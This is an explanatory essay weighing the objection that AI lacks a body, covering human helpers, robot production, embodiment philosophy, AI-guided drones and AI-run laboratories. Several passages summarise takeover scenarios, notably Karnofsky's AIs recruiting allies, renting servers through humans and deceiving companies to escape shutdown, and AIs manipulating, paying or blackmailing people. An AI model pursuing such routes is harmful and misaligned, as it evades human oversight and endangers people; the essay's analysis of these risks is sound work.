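# Robot foundation models, humanoids and the objection that AI has no body

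## The objection that AI has no body, and the reply that it soon will

A common objection to warnings about catastrophic AI risk is that AI has no body. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of catastrophe: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Someone who raises the objection may accept that software will become extremely capable and still doubt that it could cause any of these. A program on a server cannot dig, carry or shoot, and people supply its electricity. The practical embodiment objection is that AI lacks the physical means to act without people and so is not catastrophically dangerous. Some critics add a philosophical claim, that a mind needs a living body to have any goals or understanding.

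The objection that AI has no body is common in lists of reasons to doubt AI risk. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted some three dozen objections into six groups and put this one among the technical ones, close to the idea that people can always switch a machine off. He replied to it in two sentences. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that scepticism about existential risk gets wide media coverage but little rigorous attention from scholars. They tested three popular arguments by writing each out as premises and a conclusion. The objection that AI has no body can be tested the same way.

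*Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay on how to answer the objection, gives an everyday version of it. The speaker is not very concerned about strong AI, reasoning that as long as nobody puts it inside robot bodies, it has few ways to affect the real world, and that nothing confined to the internet can plot an extinction-level threat. The speaker adds that such a system would probably not turn against people while it depends on them to maintain its servers and power. This second argument concerns the AI's motives rather than its abilities, and it keeps some force even if AI does find ways to do harm, because a system that kills the people who maintain it will soon stop running.

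Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, stated the objection more prominently in January 2026, though he thinks the danger is real. *The Adolescence of Technology* asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared around 2027. Amodei imagines 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. They have no bodies, but they have every tool available to a person working remotely and can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he calls its lack of a body the "best possible counterargument".

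Amodei replies that AI could take control of existing robotic machines, such as self-driving cars, and could also speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. It may not need a physical presence anyway, he argues, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He adds in a footnote that AI could manipulate large numbers of people into doing what it wants, or pay them. He treats the missing body as the best argument against the claim that AI *could* take over, but then turns to whether it *would*, which he calls the key question.

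### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. To cause a catastrophe, AI must act on the physical world without human cooperation.
2. AI has no bodies that let it do so.
3. AI will go on lacking them for as long as the danger matters.

Therefore, people who warn of an AI catastrophe overstate the danger.

The argument fails if any of its three premises is false, but the nature of the danger depends on which one. If AI can rely on human cooperation instead of bodies, the danger begins as soon as AI is clever enough to obtain that cooperation, even without robots. If AI already controls suitable machines, the danger depends on which machines those are and how well their owners guard them. If the only false premise is that AI will remain without bodies, the objection is sound today but will fail once AI has them.

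The argument also covers less than its conclusion suggests, because its three premises are meant to rule out only a catastrophe that AI causes on its own. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction in the literature. The first is accident or misuse, such as a malicious group using AI to design a pathogen. The second is AI pursuing its own goals against human interests. A human who misuses AI already has a body, so the objection doesn't address most of the first route. Sceptics tend to accept this. Blair Fix, who defends the objection, wrote in *No AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023) that the real risk lies in what people choose to do with their tools.

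### People as hands

Premise 1 holds that AI needs to act without human cooperation. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who argues that a machine can act only if its software contains a command, which "must be connected to embodied actuators". An actuator is a device, such as a motor, valve or relay, that turns a signal into physical movement or force. The physical point is hard to dispute, since something has to move, but that thing need not belong to the AI or be a machine. It can be a person who reads an email and carries out the request in it.

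Yampolskiy makes this reply briefly, listing hired help, digital currencies, internet-connected devices and DNA synthesis as ways to affect the world from a computer. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* adds that even if building robots were physically impossible, a very intelligent and very rich AI could pay or manipulate many people into unknowingly doing what it wants. *Memetic Judo #2* argues that if an AI could not change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator, since he cannot invade a country alone either. It credits this comparison to Karl von Wendt. The essay's list of possible helpers includes remote workers and outsourcing firms that may not know their client is an AI, people who may think the AI is harmless or on their side, people acting under blackmail, and a few who want to do harm anyway.

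The dictator comparison is weaker than it seems, because an AI starts with none of the things that make soldiers obey a dictator: an office, a police force and the expectation that other soldiers will obey too. Grace (2022) argues more generally, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, that a person's power comes largely from a place in society, such as being employed, paid, listened to, or president. AI systems would likewise depend on what people allow them, and people may choose not to allow them much. If the earnings from an AI's work go to its owners, the AI does not grow rich by working. Her point concerns how much human help an AI could get and how easily, so it does not save premise 1, which requires that no amount of human help would be enough.

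Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up the question "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He answered that AIs could recruit human allies, make money through research and trading, and teleoperate robots and military equipment, which means controlling them from a distance while seeing through their sensors. He argued that if a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet set out to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, we ought to be worried, and that we ought to worry about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason.

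Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on the size of that population, which he derived from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that around 2036 someone builds an AI that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, but nothing more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Those copies could earn money and rent more hardware, which would increase their numbers.

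Karnofsky's comparison makes two large assumptions, that the AIs are hostile and that they coordinate with one another, and he defers his reasons for them. The analogy is also imperfect, because the people on the other planet have their own farms and power stations, whereas AIs run on servers that humans can unplug. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he replies that they would look for property safe from shutdown. For instance, human allies could rent servers in their own names, or the AIs could deceive a company about what the machines in its own data centre are doing. This plan is plausible, though someone might notice it at many points. The comparison still answers premise 1, because it describes a serious threat in which none of the attackers has a body within reach of Earth.

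However clever an AI is, it can use human hands only while there are humans. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, bases the strongest published version of the objection on this fact. AI depends on mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres and undersea cables, all of which people build and run. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Their argument does not rule out a permanent loss of human control, in which people stay alive and go on working. It is a strong reason to doubt that an AI would deliberately cause extinction, at least if the AI aims to outlast humanity and is not yet what Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning able to keep running and multiplying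 if every human died. *Memetic Judo #2* in effect agrees. It lists many things an AI could do without a body, but in its final scenario the AI destroys civilisation and survives on robot-based infrastructure.

### Machines that already exist

Premise 2, that AI has no suitable bodies, sounds most convincing when readers picture a body as a metal figure with arms and legs. A robot is any machine that senses its surroundings and physically acts on them under the control of a program, and few robots look like people. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms and about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Software also controls many actuators that people wouldn't usually call robots, from valves in a water plant to drone motors.

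Sienicki and Sienicki give a measured version of this reply. They argue that a body is one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. It widens the range of things an AI can do, but AI can have serious effects without it. They also caution that experiments in which language models call on outside software show particular kinds of tool use under test conditions, not that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure. So premise 2 is false as a general statement, and how much that matters depends on what each machine can do and who can lock the AI out of it.

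### Robots on the way

Those who reply that AI will soon have bodies concede, at least for argument's sake, that people and existing machines are not enough, and dispute only premise 3. Richards and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They wrote that robotics is developing far more slowly than AI and is unlikely to come close to its pace, because AI advances in a digital world where computing power grows exponentially, copying is nearly instantaneous and optimisation runs automatically. A robot arm has none of these advantages, since somebody has to build each one, and it wears out. They expected a fully automated economy to take a long time to arrive, with each major step giving people a chance to intervene.

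The same article describes foundation models, with GPT-4 as one example. Developers train these large AI models once on broad data and can then adapt them quickly to many uses. Between 2024 and 2026 robot makers adopted this approach in place of training a machine from scratch for each job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses a pretrained foundation model. Over the same period companies began producing humanoid robots in the thousands. These robots have roughly human shape and reach and can work in places built for people. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, counts more than 20,000 made in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before, though only about a tenth went into real-world use and most of the rest served research, data collection or entertainment.

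None of this shows that premise 3 is false, but the premise is a claim about speed, and the number of humanoids made in 2030 depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that humanoid production doubles every six months. At that pace, production would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to about 16 million a year in 2030. If it doubled every two years, it would reach about 90,000. Neither figure measures what the machines can do, and Wang's numbers suggest that most humanoids so far do little paid work.

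Critics also differ on the standard a robot must meet. Fix's is about the highest possible. He puts the existential risk from AI at "precisely zero" without a body that can sustain and reproduce itself, and sees no evidence that anything short of aeons of evolution can produce one. A robot able to guard a data centre or carry a weapon would fall far below that standard, but it could still make premise 3 false for some catastrophes.

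The phrase "for as long as the danger matters" makes the objection depend also on how fast AI itself advances, and forecasts of that differ widely. AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico gave a median estimate of 2045 for human-level AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. The earlier date favors the objection, because robots would have less time to improve before the AI arrives, and the AI would start out in a world where nearly all physical work still needs people.

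Richards and colleagues attribute the slowness of robotics to hardware and think clever software will not change it much, while Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up robotics research itself. If he is right, past growth is a poor guide to what happens once such AI exists. Epoch AI's production study leaves this question open, assuming throughout that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the scale-up.

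## Two versions of the objection and which one robots would answer

The objection that AI has no body can mean two things. The practical embodiment objection is that AI cannot act without people. The constitutive embodiment objection is that a system needs a body, usually a living one, to have real goals, understanding or agency. Many who hold the constitutive objection would also deny that a machine with arms and legs has these things.

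Either objection can be true while the other is false. Suppose a program on an isolated server understands its situation and wants to get out, but no machine or person will act for it. The practical objection is right about this program, but the constitutive objection is wrong because the program has a goal without having a body. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, take the example of a homing torpedo from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that sensing and moving are not enough for purposive action. If he was right, the constitutive objection holds for the torpedo, which has no goal of its own, but the practical objection fails because the torpedo can sink a ship without help after launch.

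A person can also give up one doubt and keep the other. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin revisits an April 2023 post in which she explained why advanced AI did not worry her. She had assumed that nobody would invest heavily in AI-trained robots, since training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and conventionally programmed industrial robots were cheaper. Then the humanoid maker Figure AI raised $675 million, and Skild reportedly raised close to $300 million for a robot foundation model. Constantin now accepts that the industry will build AI robots. She still thinks that agency is something special that current models lack, and that they would need it to robustly protect themselves or gather resources. No amount of investment in robots would remove this doubt. It is related to the constitutive objection but differs from it because she doesn't tie agency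 to a living body.

### A body as the source of meaning

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an influential case that intelligence needs a body. Earlier mobile robots, such as Shakey in the late 1960s, built an internal model of their surroundings, planned a route in it and only then moved. They were extremely slow, even in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing changed. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) proposed robots that react directly to what they sense. Brooks called a robot situated if it deals with the here and now of the world instead of with abstract descriptions. He called it embodied if it has a body through which it experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses next.

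Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around looking for soda cans. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour modules did not send one another messages. The module that spotted a can drove the robot until its arm lined up with the can. The arm started to reach when its modules detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. Herbert performed the separate skills many times and the whole sequence in one final demonstration. Brooks concluded that a robot can often use the world itself in place of an internal model.

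Brooks gave two reasons why a body is critical. The first is that a designer who works with a real robot cannot assume away bad sensors or slipping wheels. The second is that physical contact with the world gives a system's symbols meaning. A system that explains each symbol only with further symbols never connects them to anything else, like a reader trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. Brooks wrote that without ongoing perception of the world and participation in it, "there is no meaning for an agent".

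This is a constitutive claim, but a fairly undemanding one. To meet it, a system needs sensors, actuators and a real environment, which any working robot has, but it doesn't need to be alive.

Two replies deny that even this much is necessary. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, where a program can act and observe the results. *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009) grants that a robot acting in the world must have a body, which is true by definition, but rejects the further premise that intelligence requires a particular type of body.

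Brooks said that whether his approach would prevail was an empirical question, and the success of models trained mainly on text counts against him. He could reply that the text still means nothing to such a model. But he also held that a system can be judged intelligent only by its total behaviour in relation to its environment, and by that standard a text model with no body can count as intelligent.

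A more modest claim survives this evidence. Constantin argues that mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it, because papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an AI to invent hardware that works on the first try. On this view a body is a source of knowledge, and robots and automated laboratories would supply what the documents leave out.

### A body that has to keep itself going

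Enactivists ask for much more than Brooks does. Enactivism is a school of cognitive science that goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Its central idea is that living things bring forth a meaningful world through their own activity. Froese and Ziemke use it to explain why a robot with a body might still have no point of view.

Froese and Ziemke accept that a meaningful perspective requires a loop between sensors and motors, but deny that the loop is enough. An observer can describe almost any feedback device as pursuing a goal, and that doesn't show that the goal is the device's own. Adding motives to the control program doesn't help either. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect how the robot behaves, but they mean hunger and thirst only to the designer.

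They find the missing element in Jonas's comparison of machines with organisms. A machine exists whether it is running or at rest, so a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot. An organism has to stay active to exist, and it can fail. Food and poison matter to a bacterium because they help or end the process that the bacterium consists of.

Froese and Ziemke turn this thought into two conditions. One is constitutive autonomy, which a system has if its processes depend on one another and together keep producing the system as a distinct unit, under conditions that would otherwise break it up. The standard example is a living cell, whose metabolism builds the membrane that keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting apart. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Varela named this kind of chemical self-production autopoiesis.

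The other condition, adaptivity, comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo. Self-production alone is all or nothing, because a cell either keeps itself going or dies. An adaptive system detects when it is drifting towards the edge of the range of states in which it can survive, and acts to turn back. Conditions can then be better or worse for the system well before they kill it.

For Thompson, life is constitutive autonomy plus adaptivity, and these two conditions connect life to mind. A system that produces itself has an identity, and if it is also adaptive, it has a world that matters to it. Enactivists call this relation to a world sense-making and identify it with cognition.

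Froese and Ziemke say that their two conditions are necessary for a perspective of one's own, and they expect to find more. They concede that a precarious metabolism does not logically entail a meaningful perspective, and ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent it makes the rest of the theory. Critics doubt that it helps. *Living systems* compares enactivism with the older theory of autopoiesis, which starts from the same observation about how organisms and environments affect each other, and argues that this observation does not justify the enactivists' talk of purposes. If the critics are right, the enactivist form of the constitutive objection loses its main support, regardless of what robots can do.

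In 2001, Noel Sharkey and Tom Ziemke asked whether a robot's body could ever give it a mind. Baxter's *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* (2007) summarises their paper. In mechanistic embodiment, cognition is the control system of a machine that senses and acts. An example is Grey Walter's electronic tortoises of the 1950s, which approached or avoided light depending on their battery level. In phenomenal embodiment, cognition is a process of a living body that has its own subjective world.

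Sharkey and Ziemke warned against reading phenomenal embodiment into mechanistic embodiment. Audiences thought a horse called Clever Hans was doing arithmetic when he tapped his hoof, but investigators found that he stopped tapping when the people watching gave slight, unintended cues. Someone who watches a small robot turn towards a lamp and away from a wall may similarly say that it likes light and fears collisions, which Sharkey and Ziemke called the "clever AutoHans error". They concluded that robots built with the technology of the time could not have minds in the full sense, because people assemble them from ready-made parts, whereas an animal grows and continually renews itself. They thought researchers could still usefully study robots *as if* they were alive.

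"Embodied" therefore covers a wide range of requirements. Ziemke lists five in *Embodied AI as Science*, from weakest to strongest. The first is that a system and its environment affect each other, and the second is that they have a history of doing so. Neither necessarily requires a physical body. The third requires a physical body, the fourth a body shaped like an organism's, and the fifth a body that creates and maintains itself. A humanoid robot meets all but the last.

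In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio suggested how engineers might get closer to it. Their paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, begins by criticizing AI researchers for defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Man and Damasio want an intelligent machine to have its own overarching goal of preserving itself. They base this on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature within the narrow range it can survive. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) reports their view that today's robots lack feelings because nobody designs them to represent their internal state in a way that they could experience. The machine Man and Damasio propose would have an artificial equivalent of feeling.

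Their proposal requires less than enactivism does, because a machine can regulate its own condition without producing its own parts. Ordinary homeostasis keeps a variable such as temperature steady, while an autopoietic system keeps its own organisation steady.

### Rao's argument and Byrnes's reply

Unlike these accounts of embodiment, *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, by the writer Venkatesh Rao, makes an argument about catastrophe. Rao accepts that AI brings ordinary engineering risks, including drones that kill more efficiently and software updates that crash whole fleets of cars. But he rejects a special fear of AI as a superintelligent agent with intentions of its own. He argues roughly as follows.

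1. The special fear attributes enlarged versions of human traits, such as intelligence and intentionality, to AI.
2. These traits make sense only for something that has experience, or in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, something that there is "something it is like to be".
3. Experience of that kind requires a coherent world, with a self on one side of a boundary and everything else on the other.
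4. Text and images from the internet do not supply such a world, so a model trained on them has no such experience.

Therefore, the special fear does not apply to models like GPT-3.

Rao discusses bodies as a way around step 4. For him, a system is situated if it occupies a particular place and has a boundary. It is embodied if it consists of matter that it cares about and tries, for instance, to protect or enlarge. He regards both as partially sufficient for experience. An infant can learn to separate itself from the world because it moves around and touches things in a real world, and an AI trained in a robot body might do the same. Rao calls this route "much more promising" and says that an AI that went far enough along it might pose an alignment problem distinct from ordinary engineering, but he thinks an AI getting that far is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

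Step 4 is weaker than Rao makes it sound. If a body is only partially sufficient for experience, an AI without one might get experience in some other way. Rao allows for this and even grants that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program with no physical body that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. If a Go board can provide enough of a world, it is hard to see why a computer's file system could not.

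Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered Rao without disputing any of this. He argued that if only training in a robot body can produce an AI that understands its situation, makes plans and invents technology, people will sooner or later train AI in robot bodies. In questions that another reader posted under Rao's essay, Byrnes asked whether Rao believed that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to. Byrnes rejects all three because "never" is a very long time, nobody has solved the alignment problem, and an AI that ran the equivalent of a brilliant human mind a hundred times faster could also copy itself. He added that depending on a body would not prevent copying, since the copies could have virtual bodies in a simulated world.

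This reply largely succeeds against Rao's conclusion. Rao says where someone trying to build a dangerous AI would start, but gives no reason why companies that already train robots will not start there. His comparison with ghosts shows his confidence but does not justify it.

The reply skips a step, because Byrnes describes what the future robot can do, while Rao's test is whether it has experience. Rao could say that a very capable robot with no experience is an ordinary engineering risk. But his examples of ordinary risks include nuclear weapons that can end the world, so an ordinary risk in his sense can be as large as any that Byrnes fears. The argument therefore changes how people should classify the danger without making it smaller.

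An enactivist has a better answer to Byrnes. Training an AI in a robot body gives it a loop between sensors and motors, which Froese and Ziemke consider insufficient. A simulated body may not help either, since enactivists disagree about whether a simulation could ever be autonomous in their sense. To reply as he did before, Byrnes would have to say that people will build self-producing machines.

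Perhaps they will, but the commercial pressure that persuaded Constantin about robots is much weaker here. Froese and Ziemke remark that engineers do not want their products to fall apart when the power runs out, and a machine that exists only while it works would do that. They do see a possible practical benefit, since a system that maintains its whole organisation should withstand damage better than one that protects a few variables. But they think neither direct design nor artificial evolution can produce such a system, because both start with a designer who specifies what the agent is. Engineers would instead have to design conditions in which an agent forms by itself, which Froese and Ziemke call the hard problem of enactive AI.

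### Five machines

The difference between the objections is easier to see in particular machines.

A text-only agent is a language model that reads text and issues commands to a computer. The practical objection mostly applies to it because it has no actuators of its own, though it can write to people and send signals to other people's machines. Brooks would say that it neither perceives the physical world nor takes part in it. *Intelligence without Robots* supports the opposite view, since an agent that edits a file and checks the result is acting in a real environment. Rao would say that its training gave it no boundary between itself and the world. An enactivist would say the deeper problem is that the agent has nothing at stake, since its program can sit on a disk for a year without harm.

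A thermostat has the physical loop that the text agent lacks. It senses the temperature of a room, switches the heating on and senses the result, without human help. It is also harmless, so having a body isn't enough to defeat the practical objection. The body has to be able to do serious damage, and the controller has to be clever enough to use it. By Brooks's standard, the thermostat lacks behaviour rich enough for an observer to call intelligent. Froese and Ziemke quote a researcher who wrote that any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", has one overriding concern, namely what to do next. They reply that this is a metaphor, because the thermostat's agenda belongs to its designer.

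A humanoid run by a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands, poses a far more serious challenge to the practical objection. It can in principle pick up and use people's tools. It still lacks reliable hands, enough power, and someone or something to repair it, but these are practical problems. It also has the sensors, actuators and real surroundings that Brooks asked for, although he would have disliked its design because he wanted robots without central models or reasoning systems. An enactivist would consider it hardly an advance on the thermostat, because its goal comes from a sentence that a person typed. Someone who watches it fold a shirt and says that it wants to finish the job is making the AutoHans error.

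A robot that seeks its own charger no longer needs people to plug it in, but it still needs them to run the power station and replace its battery. Froese and Ziemke argue that such a robot has no need of its own comparable to hunger, because if it fails to find a socket, it simply stops until somebody recharges it. They also consider a harder case, EcoBot-II, a robot designed to power itself from raw biomass using microbes in its fuel cells. It is somewhat more precarious because the microbes can die. But only the microbes have a metabolism, and the robot's designers agree that the pair is closer to a symbiosis than to one self-producing creature. By Man and Damasio's standard, a charger-seeking robot regulates one of its internal conditions, but it lacks a general concern for its own survival and any way to feel how it is doing.

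The soft robot that must keep itself intact comes closest to what Man and Damasio want. It would be made of flexible material, sense tears in its skin, avoid sharp objects and seal small cuts. Unlike the charger-seeking robot, it would break down for good if it stopped protecting itself. If it also represented its condition in a way it could experience, it might satisfy Man and Damasio completely. It would probably satisfy Rao's definition of embodiment too, if protecting its body counts as caring about it.

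An enactivist would still ask who made the skin and who decided which states count as damage. Di Paolo built a simulated robot that steered towards lights and whose artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity left a set range. When he swapped its left and right light sensors, it at first turned away from the lights, but some versions then adjusted and found them again. Froese and Ziemke regard this as a weak form of adaptivity because the experimenter had chosen the range. The soft robot goes further because its breakdown would be real, but it lacks constitutive autonomy unless it also produces the parts it protects.

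For anyone worried about what AI can physically do, the humanoid matters far more than a delicate soft robot that works to keep itself intact. For an enactivist, the soft robot is more interesting than the humanoid, and a bacterium is much more interesting than either. So a robot maker could overcome the practical objection without making any progress on the constitutive one.

### The premise that the constitutive objection needs

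Progress in robotics can answer the practical objection, which is a claim about what machines can do. It can also answer Brooks's undemanding version of the constitutive objection, and Constantin's point that physical skill requires physical experience. It cannot answer the enactivist version, because stronger motors, more dexterous hands or a million more robots would not make a robot produce itself. That dispute will depend on philosophical argument, or perhaps on attempts to create artificial life from chemicals.

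The enactivist version, however, is not by itself a reason to worry less about AI. Its conclusion is that a machine has no goals of its own. A sceptic who wants to conclude that the machine is safe has to add the premise that only systems with goals, understanding or agency in this demanding sense can cause a catastrophe. Jonas's torpedo example already casts doubt on that premise, and Froese and Ziemke do not assert it. They present the lack of real agency as a problem for scientists who want to understand natural minds, and allow that it might not matter for engineering.

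## Drones, remote laboratories, industrial controls and hired people as bodies AI already has

Premise 2 of the practical embodiment objection is that AI has no bodies that let it act without human cooperation. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as a body. On a minimal definition, a body is anything that senses its surroundings and moves matter on a system's command. It need not be alive, have limbs or belong to the system. A harbour crane, a pump or a drone could be a body for a program running on another continent. So could a person who follows instructions the program sends, although a person can refuse.

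Bodies for AI are easy to find under so wide a definition, but it is harder to say what AI can get each of them to do today, who else has to cooperate, and which jobs AI cannot do for itself. It also matters whether a body lets AI affect the world or keep itself running. One command is enough to open a floodgate and release the water, but keeping a data centre going takes electricity, cooling, spare parts and repairs for as long as the AI is to run.

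In the research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, multipliercg relies on a similar distinction. Most of the physical ways AI could cause harm currently depend on people, multipliercg notes, and the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. The note links self-sufficiency, in Cotra's sense, to a lasting takeover, so AI could do serious damage long before it became self-sufficient.

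### Drones

The war in Ukraine is the clearest example of software steering machines that kill. The pilot of a small attack drone normally watches its video and steers it by radio. Jamming can break the radio link, especially in the last stretch of the flight, when the drone is low and far from its pilot. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. Once the pilot or a recognition program has picked a target in the video, onboard software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it without any link.

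The Ukrainian article *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop development", LB.ua, 2026) reports that the use of AI-guided drones in the war is growing and that jamming may stop working against them. It also considers how decoys can counter such drones, since a program that steers by what it recognises might mistake a decoy for its target.

It is less clear from the headlines how much the pilot still does. Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), quotes a user of one system who is amazed that the AI can spot and mark a target a kilometre away that the person cannot even see. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS or constant contact") is more cautious, describing AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully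 replace the operator. The two accounts are compatible if a drone can finish some strikes alone while a person still runs the mission. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, likewise treats machines that select and attack targets by themselves as a development the war is speeding up rather than normal practice.

Autonomy of this kind starts after take-off. Before that, people have to build the drone, charge its battery, attach the explosive, carry the drone within range and decide where to send it. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it succeeds, so every further strike needs another drone and more human work. Drones that return need somebody to recharge and repair them.

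A drone's guidance program can recognise vehicles and steer towards them, but it cannot make plans. The AI that people worry about is a general system that can reason about its situation. Such a system could use drones as a body only if their owners connected it to them or it broke into their controls. The war shows that software can control a lethal machine for the last part of a flight without human help, but it does not show a general AI controlling a fleet, and it is not evidence that AI could keep itself running.

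### Laboratories run by software

General-purpose language models already direct physical equipment in laboratories. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a system called Coscientist. Its planner, a copy of GPT-4, could search the web, run code, look up technical documentation and start an experiment. The researchers gave it a plate of chemicals and a liquid handler, a machine that moves measured amounts of liquid between small wells, and asked it to carry out two well-known reactions.

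Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the program for the machine. It used the wrong name for a command that controlled a heating module released after GPT-4's training data ended, so it consulted the manual and corrected the program. Chemical analysis found the intended product of both reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. In another test, at a commercial laboratory that takes its orders through software, an instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample.

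OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks later tried something similar on a far larger scale. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. In a cloud laboratory, OpenAI explains, robots carry out experiments that people run remotely through software, then return the data. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). This method needs a mixture of many ingredients, and there are far too many possible mixtures to try them all.

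GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, and a checking program rejected any that the laboratory could not make. Robots then dispensed the liquids, incubated them and measured how brightly the resulting protein glowed. GPT-5 interpreted the results and designed the next batch. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. GPT-5 designed 480 of those plates, and only two had fundamental flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two kinds of sugar. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 another team had recently reported.

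People did more of the work than the term "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the programs that ran the robots. GPT-5 could design experiments only within limits the staff set. When the early measurements varied too much, staff changed some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately. They also tested leading mixtures by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from tubes of that kind.

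Buntz (2026) adds in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that people chose the scientific problem. The biggest improvement came after the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet, data analysis tools and the other team's paper, and at the same time improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Nobody can say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5, although the model had proposed one of the other team's most important savings before it saw their paper.

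A language model chose most of what a set of robots mixed over those six months, which matters more to the question of embodiment than the credit does.

A more recent experiment needed less human attention during runs that lasted up to six days. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on GPT-5.5 measure how electrons behave in a semiconductor one or two layers thick, at a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. A person loaded the sample into the refrigerator and typed a short instruction. The agent chose a measurement, a separate program waited while the instruments worked, and another agent analysed the data and decided whether to continue, repeat the step or stop.

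With a good single-layer sample, the agent worked out the energy gap between two groups of electrons with different spins. When a poor sample gave no clear signal in the second step, the agent did roughly what a sensible physicist would have done. It tried two more measurements, skipped the rest and reported that it could not accept any result.

But Bauer and colleagues made all the agent's commands pass through a program that limited voltage, magnetic field and temperature, and that the agent could not change. Human experts also have to help prepare detailed guidance for every new type of device. The agent was autonomous in carrying out and adapting a procedure that people had already worked out.

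Connecting a model to a machine used to be slow, specialised work, which limited how many such bodies AI could have. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate any device that has a programming interface. Anthropic reports that the standard cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent used the standard to develop a controller for a laser that must hold a precise frequency. The controller recovers that frequency without human help 99.3 percent of the time. Several makers of robot arms and laboratory instruments are testing the standard or plan to support it.

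Anthropic also reports a failure at the drug company Genentech, where researchers were using Claude to run a protein test. Foam in the samples caused errors, and the researchers had to explain to Claude that the fault was physical, not a software bug. Claude has learned about the physical world from text and images, and Anthropic says its physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

Small physical faults most often bring people back into an automated laboratory. At Berkeley's A-Lab, robots mix, bake and scan new materials through the night, and an AI agent proposes the next experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But work halts if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots cannot always restart it. A graduate student then gets an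 alert, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

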